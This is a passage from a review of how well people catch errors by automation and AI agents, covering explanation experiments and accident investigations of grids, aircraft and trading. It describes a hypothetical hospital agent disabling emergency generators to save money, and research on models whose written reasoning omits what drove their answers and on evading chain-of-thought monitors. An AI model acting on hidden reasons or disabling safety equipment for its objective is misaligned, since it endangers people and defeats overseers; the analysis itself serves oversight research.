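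These experiments test Bainbridge's argument about loss of skill the least, because skill fades over months or years and an experiment usually ends the same day. The early studies that Bainbridge cites compared experienced operators with beginners, which shows what practice adds but not how quickly skill fades without practice. Users of coding agents do report losing skill, as the section on agents in use describes.

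Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that would be absurd. For grid operators, Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and solving problems by hand. Operators may welcome manual control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the plant to manual.

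## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

In most of the earlier experiments, the automation gave no reasons for what it did, but an AI agent can write out a reason for every change it makes. If the harm comes from operators not understanding why the system acts, those reasons should let them catch more errors in time.

At the hospital, this would take five steps. The explanation has to be true. The operator has to read it, understand it and decide differently because of it, and all of this has to fit inside the intervention window. The chance of catching an error this way is a product:

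P(caught) = P(true) × P(read) × P(understood) × P(changes the decision) × P(in time)

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps succeeded. If every step works 80% of the time, the operator catches 33% of errors. If the operator opens only one list of changes in ten, they can't catch more than 10% of errors, however good the explanations are.

Most experiments test only the fourth step. Researchers show an explanation to someone who has little else to look at, then check whether it changes the person's answer.

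### True and incomplete explanations

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may omit what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a truthful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

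Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that written reasoning is more revealing on tasks too hard to do without it. Models could learn to hide their purpose on such tasks, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Taking a generator out of automatic, however, is easy. A language-model agent could do it in one command, for a reason that never appears in its text. That should worry the developers (described in the section on agents in use) who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide.

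A numerical optimiser like the hospital's is easier to explain truthfully because its objective is a formula, so engineers can calculate how much each change contributed to it. But the optimiser disabled the generators only because doing so saved about $48 a day, so even a completely truthful explanation would have left out the danger.

### Reading and understanding

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions, the grid congestion tool mentioned earlier. All eight senior operators who use it took part, in their own control room at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, though some needed help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools was more moderate, at 69.

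Three of the operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They behaved almost exactly as its designers had expected, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which the operator opens a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches will move. They skipped these steps because they already knew which switches would move. That is reasonable with a familiar plan, but the same habit could let an unfamiliar switching action go unchecked.

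The trial can't show whether operators would catch a bad plan, because it didn't include one. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including bad plans in further tests. The excellent workload and usability scores come from only the three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for doing well in the first round.

GridOptions shows the advantages and disadvantages of several plans side by side, so the operator can compare them rather than just accept or reject a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* calls this a good basis but notes that the tool still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability. The paper also proposes an alert whenever the tool recommends an action for the first time. On the hospital campus, such an alert would have flagged the generators on day 3, assuming the agent had left them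 alone until then.

A trial at PNNL went less smoothly. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which one participant solved seven simulated grid problems with and without an early prototype called ACAT. The prototype recommended actions in text but gave no reasons, so the trial tests whether a person can understand a machine's advice, which is easier than understanding its reasoning.

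ACAT identified places on the grid by the numbers that engineers use in computer models. Operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate every recommendation first. The participant also thought the prototype recommended cutting customers' supply, normally a last resort, too often, and solved all seven problems without doing so. The participant gave an average rating of 1.9 out of 5 when asked whether it was clear how ACAT would help with decisions.

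Hospital staff have similar preferences. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* reports interviews with ten technicians who classify sleep stages from brain recordings. Eight of the ten wanted clinically sound explanations, and some wanted them in the terms of the manuals they had trained with. They said that without such an explanation, checking the AI's answer was as much work as doing the job again.

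### Changing the decision

People may still follow bad advice after they have read and understood an explanation. Explanations can reduce or worsen automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Sometimes they had no help from AI. Otherwise they saw a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data such as vital signs, or both.

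Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference.

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that the annotations failed even when they contained evidence against the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought it had overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Annotations without a prediction helped less than annotations with one when the AI was right, and did less damage when it was wrong. This is some reason to show operators the facts without a prediction.

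In a December 2025 talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods wrote on a slide that "AI explanation did not improve joint performance", meaning the performance of people and AI together. The remark is probably based on the nurse experiment. The slide doesn't name a study, but it also lists a mix of helpful and harmful effects that depended on the difficulty of the problem, which matches that experiment. If so, the remark applies to one kind of annotation on one kind of display, tested mostly on students.

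Another medical experiment had a similar result with practising clinicians. A biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have revealed the error, but it didn't help the clinicians regain their accuracy.

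Other experiments have had better results. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training who were interpreting radiology reports. When both the AI and unaided readers were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the correct answer, apparently because a bad explanation can prompt people to think again.

Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer, have also helped. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to judge stroke patients' movements with an AI system's help. Participants relied on the AI's wrong answers 21% less with counterfactual explanations than with explanations that highlighted the most important features. With 17 participants,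 the size of the effect is uncertain.

The most important factor may be whether an explanation makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to follow. When checking the explanation was as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it. The clinicians' case is harder to explain this way, since the irrelevant cue was on the screen. Perhaps they had to know that the cue was irrelevant and consider that an AI system might treat it as relevant.

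### What the averages hide

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effect sizes in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Performance of people and AI together | Difference, g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
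| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Same comparison, choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Same comparison, creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In one study they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI by itself. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By this reasoning, the hospital's operator should have been good at overruling the agent about the generators, because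 the operator knew what the generators were for.

The AI's explanations made no significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. That may be good advice, but the average effect could be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm. The results also varied greatly between experiments, all of which predate today's agents.

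Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how many AI errors people catch. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an AI system chooses between two options and is right 90% of the time, and a person accepts 80% of its recommendations regardless of quality. Now suppose that explanations raise acceptance to 90%:

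| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Final decisions that are right | 74% | 82% |
| AI errors that the person catches | 20% | 10% |

These explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, even though they halved the number of errors people caught. The last row matters more for a system that is nearly always right but occasionally disastrous. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and somewhere in between, and reporting the results for each separately.

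Newer reviews have not settled the question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, in line with the +0.64 above. Explanations and statements of uncertainty were prominent in 53 studies, where they sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

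Explanations might work better if people could learn from them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, looking for aids to learning such as practice trials and feedback on whether each answer was correct. It argues that feedback teaches people when to rely on an AI system, and that explanations could help by directing their attention to the right features. The hospital's operator would have had trouble learning this way, because the feedback on day 4 was a lower energy bill and the mistake did not become clear until the storm.

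### Explanations take time

The PNNL participant was slower with ACAT on four of the seven problems. The slowest problem took 15 minutes 18 seconds with the tool and 7 minutes 48 seconds without it. For comparison, the exercise manual allowed 15 minutes to correct the most serious voltage problems. The participant said that interpreting ACAT's results took longer than solving the problem without them.

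Those times are weak evidence, since they come from one participant who was still learning the simulated grid and saw every problem at least twice. The extra time on the slowest problem also had a benefit, as the participant checked the recommendation more thoroughly and made smaller changes to the grid than without the tool. On another problem, the participant took about half as long with ACAT and found a complete solution in a test copy of the grid. But when applying that solution to the simulated live grid, the participant left out one action, confident that the rest would be enough, and some equipment stayed outside its limits.

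Even a short explanation can cause a long delay when alerts are queuing. In the earlier example with 18 alerts an hour, the average alert took 30 minutes to clear. If reading an explanation adds 15 seconds to each three-minute review, the average rises to 130 minutes. If the explanation instead saves 15 seconds, because the operator no longer has to look up what the equipment does, the average falls to about 16 minutes.

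*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. The hospital's exit lighting has a ten-second limit and the trip to the generators takes six minutes, so the last time to decide is almost six minutes before the power goes out. An explanation during the outage would come too late, but one on day 3 would have left more than three weeks to act.

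Grid operators face a similar choice between early and late explanations. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed TenneT operators thinking aloud and found that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but less time is left. They propose letting operators explore several scenarios with the AI a day ahead. In an emergency, the operator would give the AI limits, such as one region and under five minutes, and choose a single plan from the results. This is a design study, so it doesn't show whether operators would catch more errors.

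Larger trials may provide better evidence. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has prepared 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. The test protocols cover trust, workload, simulated failures and cyberattacks. To test whether explanations help people catch AI errors, the trials would also need to include some advice that is convincing but wrong.

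### Wording the generators' message

Suppose the hospital's agent had written "Removed idle load, saving $48 a day" on day 4. That message probably would not have alerted the operator, who wanted savings and had no reason to ask which load it was. The electrical engineer might have asked, but didn't watch the dashboard, and the technician was looking at the lamps.

| Message | Probable effect on the operator |
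|---|---|
| "Removed idle load, saving $48 a day" | Looks like a success, and names no equipment |
| "GEN-1, GEN-2, GEN-3: mode 0" | Names the equipment, but the operator has to know what mode 0 means |
| "Generators taken off standby. Low risk: no outages in the past year" | Names the equipment, but offers a reason to stop checking |
| "All 3 emergency generators are out of automatic. If the grid fails now, none will start. There is no maintenance booking." | States the danger in familiar terms, and is easy to check |

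The second message has the same fault as ACAT's numbers. The third contains a verdict, "low risk", and the nurse experiment suggests that this could influence operators more than the rest of the message.

Like the therapists' explanations, the fourth message is counterfactual, but it describes what would happen to the building rather than what would change the AI's answer. An operator can see the problem without understanding the optimiser, and can confirm it by asking someone to look at three switches. The message's last sentence also rules out planned maintenance, the innocent explanation that misled the technician.

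Good wording would achieve little if the message were line 212 in a list that nobody opened. The message would have to appear above the savings and stay there until somebody dealt with it. It also shouldn't depend on the agent's description of the equipment. In the earlier case, the heater was mislabelled, so even the agent's most honest explanation would be "room heater switched off". A message based on readings from the generator itself, such as its control setting and coolant temperature, would avoid that problem.

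A small experiment could test these predictions. Researchers could give hospital operators a realistic day of changes, including the one to the generators, along with other work, and vary only the message. If the first wording alerted 10% of operators and the fourth 50%, a trial with 20 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers shouldn't tell participants that anything is wrong, because the operator in the hospital example didn't know either.

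## Accident investigations: power grids, aircraft and trading

In real accidents, the failures are unplanned and the operators are professionals with a lot to lose, whereas in the experiments researchers chose what would go wrong and when. Investigators can often use logs, phone recordings and interviews to work out what the operators could see from minute to minute.

The machines in the cases below were alarm programs, relays, autopilots and an order router, all of which followed fixed rules that engineers could read afterwards. Investigators did not trace any of the cases to an AI agent, and in Texas the fault lay mainly in a list of customers. The cases can show how people lose track of fast automation and how the parts of a system can work against each other, but not how often AI agents make mistakes or how an investigation would go if engineers could not work out why a system had acted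 as it did.

### Ohio, August 2003: alarms that stopped working

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The United States and Canada set up a joint task force, which published its final report in April 2004. The report traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

| Time | What happened |
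|---|---|
| 12:15 | A monitoring program at MISO, which coordinated the region's grids, stops giving reliable results |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails without telling anyone |
| 15:05 | A major power line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 16:05 | A fourth line, overloaded by the loss of the others, disconnects, and operators can no longer contain the failure |
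| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

Opacity was the main problem. FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to tell them about changes, so when the alarms stopped, the grid appeared to be running normally. They took almost an hour and a half to realise that the alarms had failed. Bainbridge had raised this problem twenty years earlier, when she asked who would notice if an alarm broke.

Other people had some of the information the operators lacked. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarms had crashed. They restarted the servers and thought that had solved the problem, but did not check with the control room. A neighbouring company phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and found no reason to worry. Both were coordination failures that might have been resolved by asking the right person one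 question.

The events at MISO closely resemble those at the hospital. While looking into a fault, an analyst turned off the monitoring program's automatic runs, which were scheduled every five minutes. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

Only the last few minutes of the cascade were too fast for anyone to stop by hand. Before that, the operators had an hour between the loss of the first line and the loss of the fourth. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected would have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted about 61,800 megawatts of demand.

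That calculation is more persuasive about how the grid would have behaved than about how its operators would have. It depends on an operator being willing to black out a large part of two cities on a summer afternoon, while the lights are still on everywhere, because of what a screen shows. Working alarms would have made that decision possible, but still difficult.

### Texas, February 2021: power cuts that reached the gas supply

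The Texas blackouts of February 2021 are the closest real parallel to the disabled generators. FERC, the federal energy regulator, investigated them with NERC and its regional bodies, and they published their findings that November.

During a severe cold spell, power stations across Texas froze or ran short of fuel. Soon after 1 a.m. on February 15, the grid operator ERCOT began ordering local utilities to cut off customers. Just before 2 a.m., the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, dropped below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations would have disconnected to protect their equipment, and the whole grid might have collapsed. ERCOT's cuts, which eventually reached 20,000 megawatts, prevented that. But more than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days, and more than 200 died.

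Many Texan power stations burn natural gas, and some of the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply the gas run on electricity. Local companies kept lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, to spare during a power cut. Most of the gas production and processing sites the investigators surveyed were not on these lists. So some of the cuts made to save the grid reduced the gas supply to its power stations, which made more cuts necessary.

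This loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. Gas production had started to fall before the first cut, and frozen equipment caused more of the power station failures than fuel shortages did. How much harm the loop did is harder to determine. The investigators attributed about a fifth of the lost gas production to power losses, but that share includes sites where the weather had brought down the lines.

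It was mainly a coordination failure. The gas companies knew what their sites did, but the electricity companies deciding which circuits to cut did not. An electricity meter records how much power a compressor uses, not whether a power station depends on it, just as the equipment list in the earlier example did not distinguish the heater from any other. An operator with nine minutes to save a grid has no time to call customers and ask what each one does, so the list of sites to keep powered had to be right before the storm.

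One of the investigators' recommendations is even closer to the hospital case. They wanted grid operators to exclude critical gas sites from schemes that pay customers to use less electricity in an emergency. A site in such a scheme would be paid to switch itself off, regardless of the effect on the power station it supplied with gas. The hospital's agent had the same kind of objective, but without an emergency to justify it.

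### Virginia, July 2024: backup power that worked too well

The problem in northern Virginia arose because the backup systems of many data centres all worked, whereas the generators in the hospital example never started.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* explains that automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because such faults often clear. The equipment made three attempts from each end, the first from both ends at once. The fault was still there each time, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, including the one from the original short circuit. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, for a total of about a third of a second.

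Many data centres switch to their own backup supply after a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres.

Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a big power station, but they had not expected to lose this much demand at once. The loss left too much supply, and frequency and voltage both rose. Frequency took about four minutes to settle, and the operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. According to NERC, neither reached a dangerous level.

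The line's controls tried to restore the supply and the data centres protected their computers, both sensible responses. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in Power Magazine, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, calls this a case of two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. Savalia points out that the event would have looked like a clean success inside each building. The hospital's dashboard also showed good news.

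Based on the times in NERC's review, no three dips would have fallen within one minute if the line's second round of attempts had started 45 seconds later, with the other intervals unchanged. But the margin would have been less than half a second, so a data centre with a slightly longer counting period would still have disconnected from the grid. It would be safer for the two sides to compare their settings, but each would need to know that the other has such settings.

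Opacity explains why they did not, since the counters were inside customers' buildings, where the grid operators could not see them. The speed of the events then kept people from helping, because nobody can diagnose a counting rule in 16 seconds.

The investigation did not prevent a repeat. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 in July 2026, its largest ever. In the 2026 event, 2,970 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. The operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. Six days before that event, FERC had ordered NERC to write binding rules for such customers, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through a voltage dip until 2027.

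### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: 79 seconds

Shortly after noon on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026.

The failure concerned voltage, which grid operators control partly through reactive power. This power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, so the voltage rises when that equipment disconnects.

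The timeline below combines the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press presentation, with the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators calm them by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorb less reactive power |
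| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power |

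Spanish operators had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped, but they had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The operators had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during the swings. The final voltage rise began 57 seconds before the first big disconnection and 79 seconds before Spain and Portugal fell out of step. The operators therefore had about a minute to notice the rise, choose a reactor and connect it.

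The problem was speed, and the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors rather than quicker operators. This supports the earlier argument for leaving people out of very fast loops, at least when the machine has one narrow task.

The operators missed much of the warning they could have had because they could not see important data. pv magazine reports that they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount that power stations were providing. They also could not see most rooftop solar panels, many of which switched themselves off as the voltage rose. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the voltage on the high-voltage side of the first transformer to disconnect as 417.9 kilovolts. This was below both Spain's limit of 435 and the stricter limit of 420 in most of Europe, so an operator looking at that reading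 would have had no reason to act.

The chain of disconnections was a coordination failure. A plant that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, but it also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage at the next plant. Some owners had set their equipment to disconnect at voltages below those the rules required it to withstand. Spain's rules made this worse by letting the grid run at voltages very close to the level at which plants could legally disconnect.

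As a last defence, automatic systems then disconnected customers, as they were designed to do. This is the right response when there is too little generation, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the blackout, but that more spinning machinery, a popular remedy at the time, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

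Restoring power exposed other weaknesses. Some power stations that were supposed to start without help from the grid had trouble doing so, and several attempts to rebuild the grid region by region failed. Like the hospital's generators, these stations had seemed fine until they were needed. The panel recommended realistic tests of such stations every three years.

### Whether AI failed in Spain

Some accounts blame AI for the blackout in Spain. Xiao and colleagues use it as an example of AI failure in energy grids. They write that the Spanish grid used AI extensively, and that AI systems meant for forecasting and stability gave no early warning and effectively stopped responding.

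ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the causes as swings in the power flow, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differing voltage practices, rapid cuts in output, disconnections and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. The investigation panel's diagram of causes adds the hand-operated reactors. Neither the summary nor the diagram lists AI. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told reporters, "This isn't about high technology; it's something we've been able to do for decades."

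Xiao and colleagues also say that a loss of about 15 gigawatts within five seconds triggered the blackout. The panel found that the grid lost about 2.5 gigawatts over roughly 78 seconds before Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The larger figure probably describes the collapse itself rather than its trigger.

Spanish operators may well have used machine learning to forecast wind and sunshine, as many grid operators do. A better forecasting system might have detected the danger, but that would make AI a possible remedy that was missing, not a cause. Xiao and colleagues' more general point, that some measurements are too slow to capture fast events, fits the panel's findings quite well without involving AI.

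### Aircraft: modes, handovers and seconds

Pilots have supervised complicated automation for longer than most operators, and investigators examine their accidents in unusual detail. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, tracing how mismatches developed between the automation, the crew and the actual situation. Woods lists their findings.

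Many of them concern configuration, meaning which automatic systems are on, in which mode, and what they control. The configuration can change with a poor signal to the crew, or none. Crews can be unsure whether they or the automation have authority over a function. When a change of control is difficult to manage, it tends to come late and suddenly, and the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already in trouble.

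Each of these problems is worse when time is short. Misbehaving automation can speed up events during a busy part of the flight, when the crew has less time for diagnosis than it expected. One automatic system can also hide another's fault by compensating for it until the aircraft is harder to recover. Rayo and colleagues also found that links between systems can turn planned backups into a single point of failure, as happened when one agent controlled all three of the hospital's generators.

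Several of these patterns occurred together in an accident at Amsterdam on February 25, 2009, which the Dutch Safety Board investigated. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was coming in to land on autopilot when one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, wrongly read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that altimeter and reduced the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

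The autopilot used the other altimeter, which was working, and raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the approach path as it slowed. This hid the autothrottle's error, because the aircraft was still where it should have been.

The pilots' displays showed the change of mode with the word RETARD. But the pilots had joined the approach path from above and needed to lose height and speed, so they expected the engines to be at idle. By the time the aircraft had slowed to the right speed, they were busy with the landing checklist, and the engines stayed at idle.

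At about 460 feet, the controls shook to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took control, the first officer let go, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Full power came about nine seconds after the warning, which was too late, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

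Opacity was the problem during the approach, when the crew did not understand why the engines were idle. Coordination failed first between two automatic systems that were using different values for the aircraft's height, and then between two pilots and an autothrottle during the handover. The speed of events mattered in the last few seconds, but the crew would have had plenty of time if they had understood the autothrottle's mode a minute earlier.

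Rayo and colleagues also found that crews are central to resolving such problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation. For example, the Dutch investigators found that the same aircraft's altimeter had failed in the same way on two of the previous eight landings. Both times the crew switched off the autothrottle, added power by hand and landed safely.

### Knight Capital, August 2012: a fix that spread the fault

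Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, its automatic order router bought and sold shares that nobody had asked it to trade. The settlement with the US financial regulator, the SEC, gives most of the history (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

- 2003: Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers.
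- 2005: Programmers move the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They do not test Power Peg again.
- From July 27, 2012: A technician installs new software on the router's servers in stages and misses one of the eight. The new software reuses a signal that once switched on Power Peg.
- August 1, 8:01 a.m.: An internal system starts sending emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens.
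- 9:30 a.m.: The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg, which keeps on trading because nothing tells it that the orders are complete.
- About 45 minutes later: Knight stops the orders.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

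Senior staff noticed almost immediately that an account was filling up with unexpected shares. Of the four parts of intervention delay, understanding took up nearly all the time. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the unexpected shares came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

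The router stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the cause. The team then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, according to SiliconANGLE (2013). Undoing the latest change is a standard response to a new fault and often works, but this fault was in the old code. Customers' orders therefore started to trigger Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses grew.

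Disconnecting the router would have worked whether or not the new software was to blame, while the fix would have been right only if it was. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router first and no automatic limit that would have done so, although another of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically after large losses.

The coordination failures were small and ordinary. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. One part of its system recorded that customers' orders were complete, but never passed this on to the router. The emails went out 89 minutes before the market opened, but to people who did not normally read them.

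### Hindsight

The 97 emails named the faulty code and arrived in time for staff to act, but Knight had not designed them as alerts. Whether staff were careless to ignore them depends on how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. Ignoring them was a reasonable habit if staff received a hundred a day, but careless if they normally received none.

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Investigators are at risk of this hindsight bias because they know the outcome from the start. They can search the record for the signal that mattered, while the operator had to pick it out from all the others without knowing there was anything to find. In Ohio, the phone call about a line that had disconnected and come back was one of many that afternoon.

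Good investigations reduce the bias by reconstructing what was on the screen at each moment and asking why an action made sense to the person who took it. In the Amsterdam case, the pilots did fail to watch their speed, but that doesn't explain why three trained people in the cockpit all missed it. It is more useful to know that the engines were doing what the pilots expected, but for the wrong reason, because a designer can work on that problem.

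Claims about what would have prevented an accident need extra care because the accident can't be repeated to test them. The Ohio and Spanish investigators tested their claims with simulations, which is better than relying on intuition. But a simulation can only establish that an action would have worked, not whether an operator would have taken it.

### The recoveries that nobody investigates

The flight recorder still held data from earlier landings, so the Dutch investigators could see three altimeter faults and two successful recoveries, not just the one fault and failed recovery on the flight that crashed. Three cases are a tiny sample, but they give a very different impression of how well crews deal with this fault than the crash alone would.

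Accident reports, and research that uses them, nearly always lack this comparison, because a crew that recovers may not file a report. Perez Gago (2025), for example, studied how pilots respond to system failures, using official investigation reports from around the world between 2000 and 2024. Such a collection is useful for learning how recoveries go wrong, but not for estimating what share of them do, since most successes never lead to an investigation.

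In 2019, Holbrook and colleagues at NASA estimated how often pilots manage malfunctions. Earlier cockpit observations had suggested that crews deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Applied to 244 million airline departures over ten years, that makes nearly 49 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction. The researchers estimated that about 310 accidents over the same period involved human error, or one for roughly every 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction.

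Most of the malfunctions were probably minor, and many of the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing, so the 49 million figure is not a count of crashes that pilots prevented. The 20% is also an estimate from a sample of flights. But even if only one malfunction in a thousand was dangerous, pilots would have handled more than 150 dangerous ones for every accident involving human error. Anyone who wants to remove people from a system because human error appears in most of its accidents should also count the malfunctions that people handled safely.

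No comparable total exists for grids, but some recoveries are on record. PJM's operators dealt with all three of the large data centre losses in Virginia without any serious effect on other customers. Woods makes a similar point about large computing services, whose staff handle a steady stream of threatening incidents well while outsiders hear only about the outages. The Spanish panel recommended that grid companies examine every unexpected disconnection of a power plant, even when nothing else goes wrong that day. That would give investigators some of the missing cases and might reveal a bad setting before it contributes to a blackout.

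### Gaps in the record

Even a thorough investigation depends on the available records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the Spanish panel's explanation that it could not determine why some plants disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault records. The panel also could not always establish the order of events, because so much happened within a few seconds that small differences between the clocks at different sites could reverse the apparent order of two events.

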